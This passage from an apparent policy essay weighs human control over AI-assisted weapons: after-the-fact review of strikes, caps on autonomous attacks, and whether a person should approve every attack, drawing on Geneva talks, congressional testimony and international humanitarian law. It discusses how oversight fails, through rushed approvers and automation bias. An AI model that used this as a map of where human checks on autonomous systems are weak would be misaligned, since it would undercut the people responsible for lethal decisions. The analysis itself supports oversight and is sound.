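The same review can still help to control the system if a rejected report leads someone to change what the weapon does next. How much harm this prevents depends on how often reviewers catch the error and how quickly someone acts. Suppose the software mistakes irrigation pipes for launch tubes once a day, causing a wrongful strike each time. If reviewers read each report the same day and catch 70% of these errors, there will be about 1.4 wrongful strikes, on average, by the time they catch one. If the force then takes a week to confirm the problem and suspend the label, seven more will follow, for a total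 of about eight. Acting within a day would reduce the total to about two. If reviewers lacked independent evidence and caught only 10% of the errors, the average total with a week's delay would be 17.

The reviewer needs direct contact with someone who can suspend a label, a software version or a type of mission. A monthly report to the supplier would be too slow.

A limit on how many attacks a weapon can carry out on its own, discussed in Geneva, could tie review more closely to launches. The December 2025 draft included the limit. The chair later suggested dropping it, and Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked for it back. Norway described it as a practical way to make the system return to a person for new authority. An armed force could also make that authority depend on the reviews. A commander might authorise 20 strikes and then have to read the findings on all 20 before authorising more,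 so the reviews could affect later strikes, though not the ones reviewed.

Correction of this kind works best for errors that repeat. Joseph Chapa, the former officer who studies military ethics, told Congress that statistical AI systems can produce very different outputs after small changes in their inputs. If every mistake looks different, finding one may not help prevent the next, and the only safe response may be to stop using the software for that task.

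Even at its best, this kind of control allows somebody to die before it takes effect. A system that corrects itself within a day might meet the tracking condition if one judges it over a month, but it did not meet that condition for the driver of the first lorry. Such a delay is tolerable when the targets are empty drones, but very hard to defend when they are people.

### Whether a person should approve every attack

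Many of the proposals above assume that some attacks can go ahead without anyone approving them individually. Those who reject this can argue first that people can notice reasons to hold fire that software misses, second that approvers use this ability in practice, third that requiring approval prevents more wrongful harm than other safeguards would, and fourth that approval makes someone answerable for the death. Critics dispute different steps, and some accept the early ones but reject the conclusion.

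#### People can notice what software misses

The congressional hearing opened with an example that supports individual approval. In Kirkuk in 2004, US Army squad leader Nick Ellison came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were brothers of a bridegroom, celebrating his wedding. Software programmed to attack anyone firing a machine gun would have identified them as targets.

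Defenders of human approval also make an argument that does not depend on how accurate the software is. They hold that before someone is killed, another person should consider that individual and decide whether to kill them. If a machine kills everyone who fits a profile, nobody has done this, even if everyone killed was a lawful target.

Critics can reply that Ellison was close enough to see a man's face, whereas an approver may have only a still image with a box around it. People also misread situations under stress. The crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner they believed was a fighter descending towards them, although their system had correctly recorded that it was climbing. Software can also add information. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told Congress that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery.

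Defenders of human approval would gladly accept that an approver needs better evidence, and these replies do not show that the approver is unnecessary. The first step of the argument seems right for attacks on people, where much depends on intention, surrender and injury. Because a missile cannot surrender, the step is much weaker when the target is a missile heading towards a ship.

#### Approvers use this ability in practice

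This step has the most evidence against it. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies and concludes that people are generally unable to do the oversight these policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed software. An agency can buy a doubtful system, point to the official who has the final say, and avoid asking whether it should use the system at all.

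Green studied civilian government, where officials usually have more time than a targeting officer and are not under fire. The military evidence is mixed. Most participants in the drone simulation abandoned their own identification when a machine gave a different one, while West Point cadets who could look at the picture again seldom followed wrong advice.

Defenders of human review have a good answer to Green. People chose the twenty-second review time, and they could require ten minutes and a second source instead. If approval fails because commanders allow too little time and information, they can provide more of both or attack fewer targets.

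Green would probably accept part of this. He does not want agencies to replace the official with software. He wants them to justify using an algorithm for the decision, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both for public review before using the algorithm. A targeting office could not publish every detail, but it could meet the same burden of proof before a legislature's defence committee or an independent inspector.

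The second step is therefore false as a general claim. It may be true of a particular room, but the only way to find out is to take measurements there.

#### Approval prevents more harm than other safeguards

Some governments rely mainly on design, testing and limits on use for control. In Geneva, Israel said that people can exercise judgement through system design, operating parameters and mission planning, without continuous supervision. Britain warned that focusing only on responsibility at a single point could miss other controls that support lawful conduct. In Singapore's air-defence example, a person who has to approve each interception may approve it too late.

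The ICRC also thinks that some weapons can lawfully operate without live approval, but it disagrees with Israel about what should replace it. The ICRC thinks limits on targets, area and duration, and the ability to deactivate the weapon, are required every time, even if the details vary. Israel regards such measures as tools that a state may use where appropriate, and Canada also denied that they are cumulative obligations. Russia, speaking to the conference's preparatory committee, would leave the forms of control to each state. Anyone who proposes limits on use instead of approval should say whether the limits are compulsory, because limits that a commander can drop on a busy day offer no more protection than a hurried approval.

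Defenders can point out that approval also slows the killing. Twenty approvers who spend five minutes on each nomination can start at most 1,440 attacks in a shift. Software without approvers has no such limit, so one faulty label can lead to attacks across a whole front before anyone reads a report. Critics can reply that a cap on the number of attacks would also slow the killing, without depending on anyone's alertness. But a cap cannot recognise a surrender, as the approver was supposed to do.

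Limits set in advance also depend on the judgment of the people who set them. Feldstein observed that if commanders accept a certain level of civilian harm, the machine operates within a framework that people defined. Mysyshyn said that if people build a system on the assumption that certain demographic traits make someone a lawful target, AI will not correct that assumption. An approver who looked closely at an individual case might at least refuse to approve it.

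Human approval and limits on the system tend to catch different errors, so they are only partly alternatives. Limits work even when everyone is tired, and they contain mistakes that nobody has noticed. A well-informed approver can respond to something that nobody foresaw. There is a strong case for using both for attacks on people. Against incoming missiles and drones, a tested system with tight limits and a supervisor who can switch it off may be more humane, because delay also kills people.

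#### Approval makes someone answerable

Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also call the attack off if it becomes apparent that it is not. An approver shares the duty to verify, and a supervisor with a working stop button probably shares the duty to call off. A reviewer who opens the report an hour later can do neither, and is not responsible for that strike. (The United States, Israel and Türkiye are not parties to the protocol, though much of it reflects customary law that binds them anyway.)

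In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares operators of automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human takes the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the technology. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447. An officer who approved the irrigation lorry from a coarse image would fit this pattern, because the log would record a human decision and the supplier could say that its software had only made a suggestion.

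Defenders reply that removing the approver might leave nobody to blame. The commander could point to the programmer, the programmer to the training data and the supplier to the commander. Campaigners accept this danger, but Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) maintains that meaningful responsibility requires meaningful control. On that view, having someone press a button without control gives an armed force a person to punish but makes nobody truly responsible.

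The six-part test suggests a fairer way to divide blame. A reviewer should answer for an error that the available evidence showed and that they had the time, training and authority to act on. Whoever set the 20-second limit should answer for errors that nobody could have caught in that time. A supplier that knew its software confused pipes with launch tubes should answer for not disclosing it. Courts may not divide blame this way, and criminal liability usually also depends on what a person knew or intended, but an armed force can still write this division into its orders in advance.

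Reviewers can protect themselves, and sometimes others, by recording what information they lacked. A note such as "Accepted on the nomination alone, no second source available" takes a few seconds to type. If the form has no space for it, the reviewer should send it to a superior in writing. A written warning also matters legally when it concerns a possible crime, such as a second strike on a wounded man. Under Article 86 of the protocol, superiors can be responsible for a subordinate's breach if they had information that should have alerted them and failed to take feasible steps to prevent or punish it. A commander who had read the reviewer's warning would find it hard to claim ignorance.
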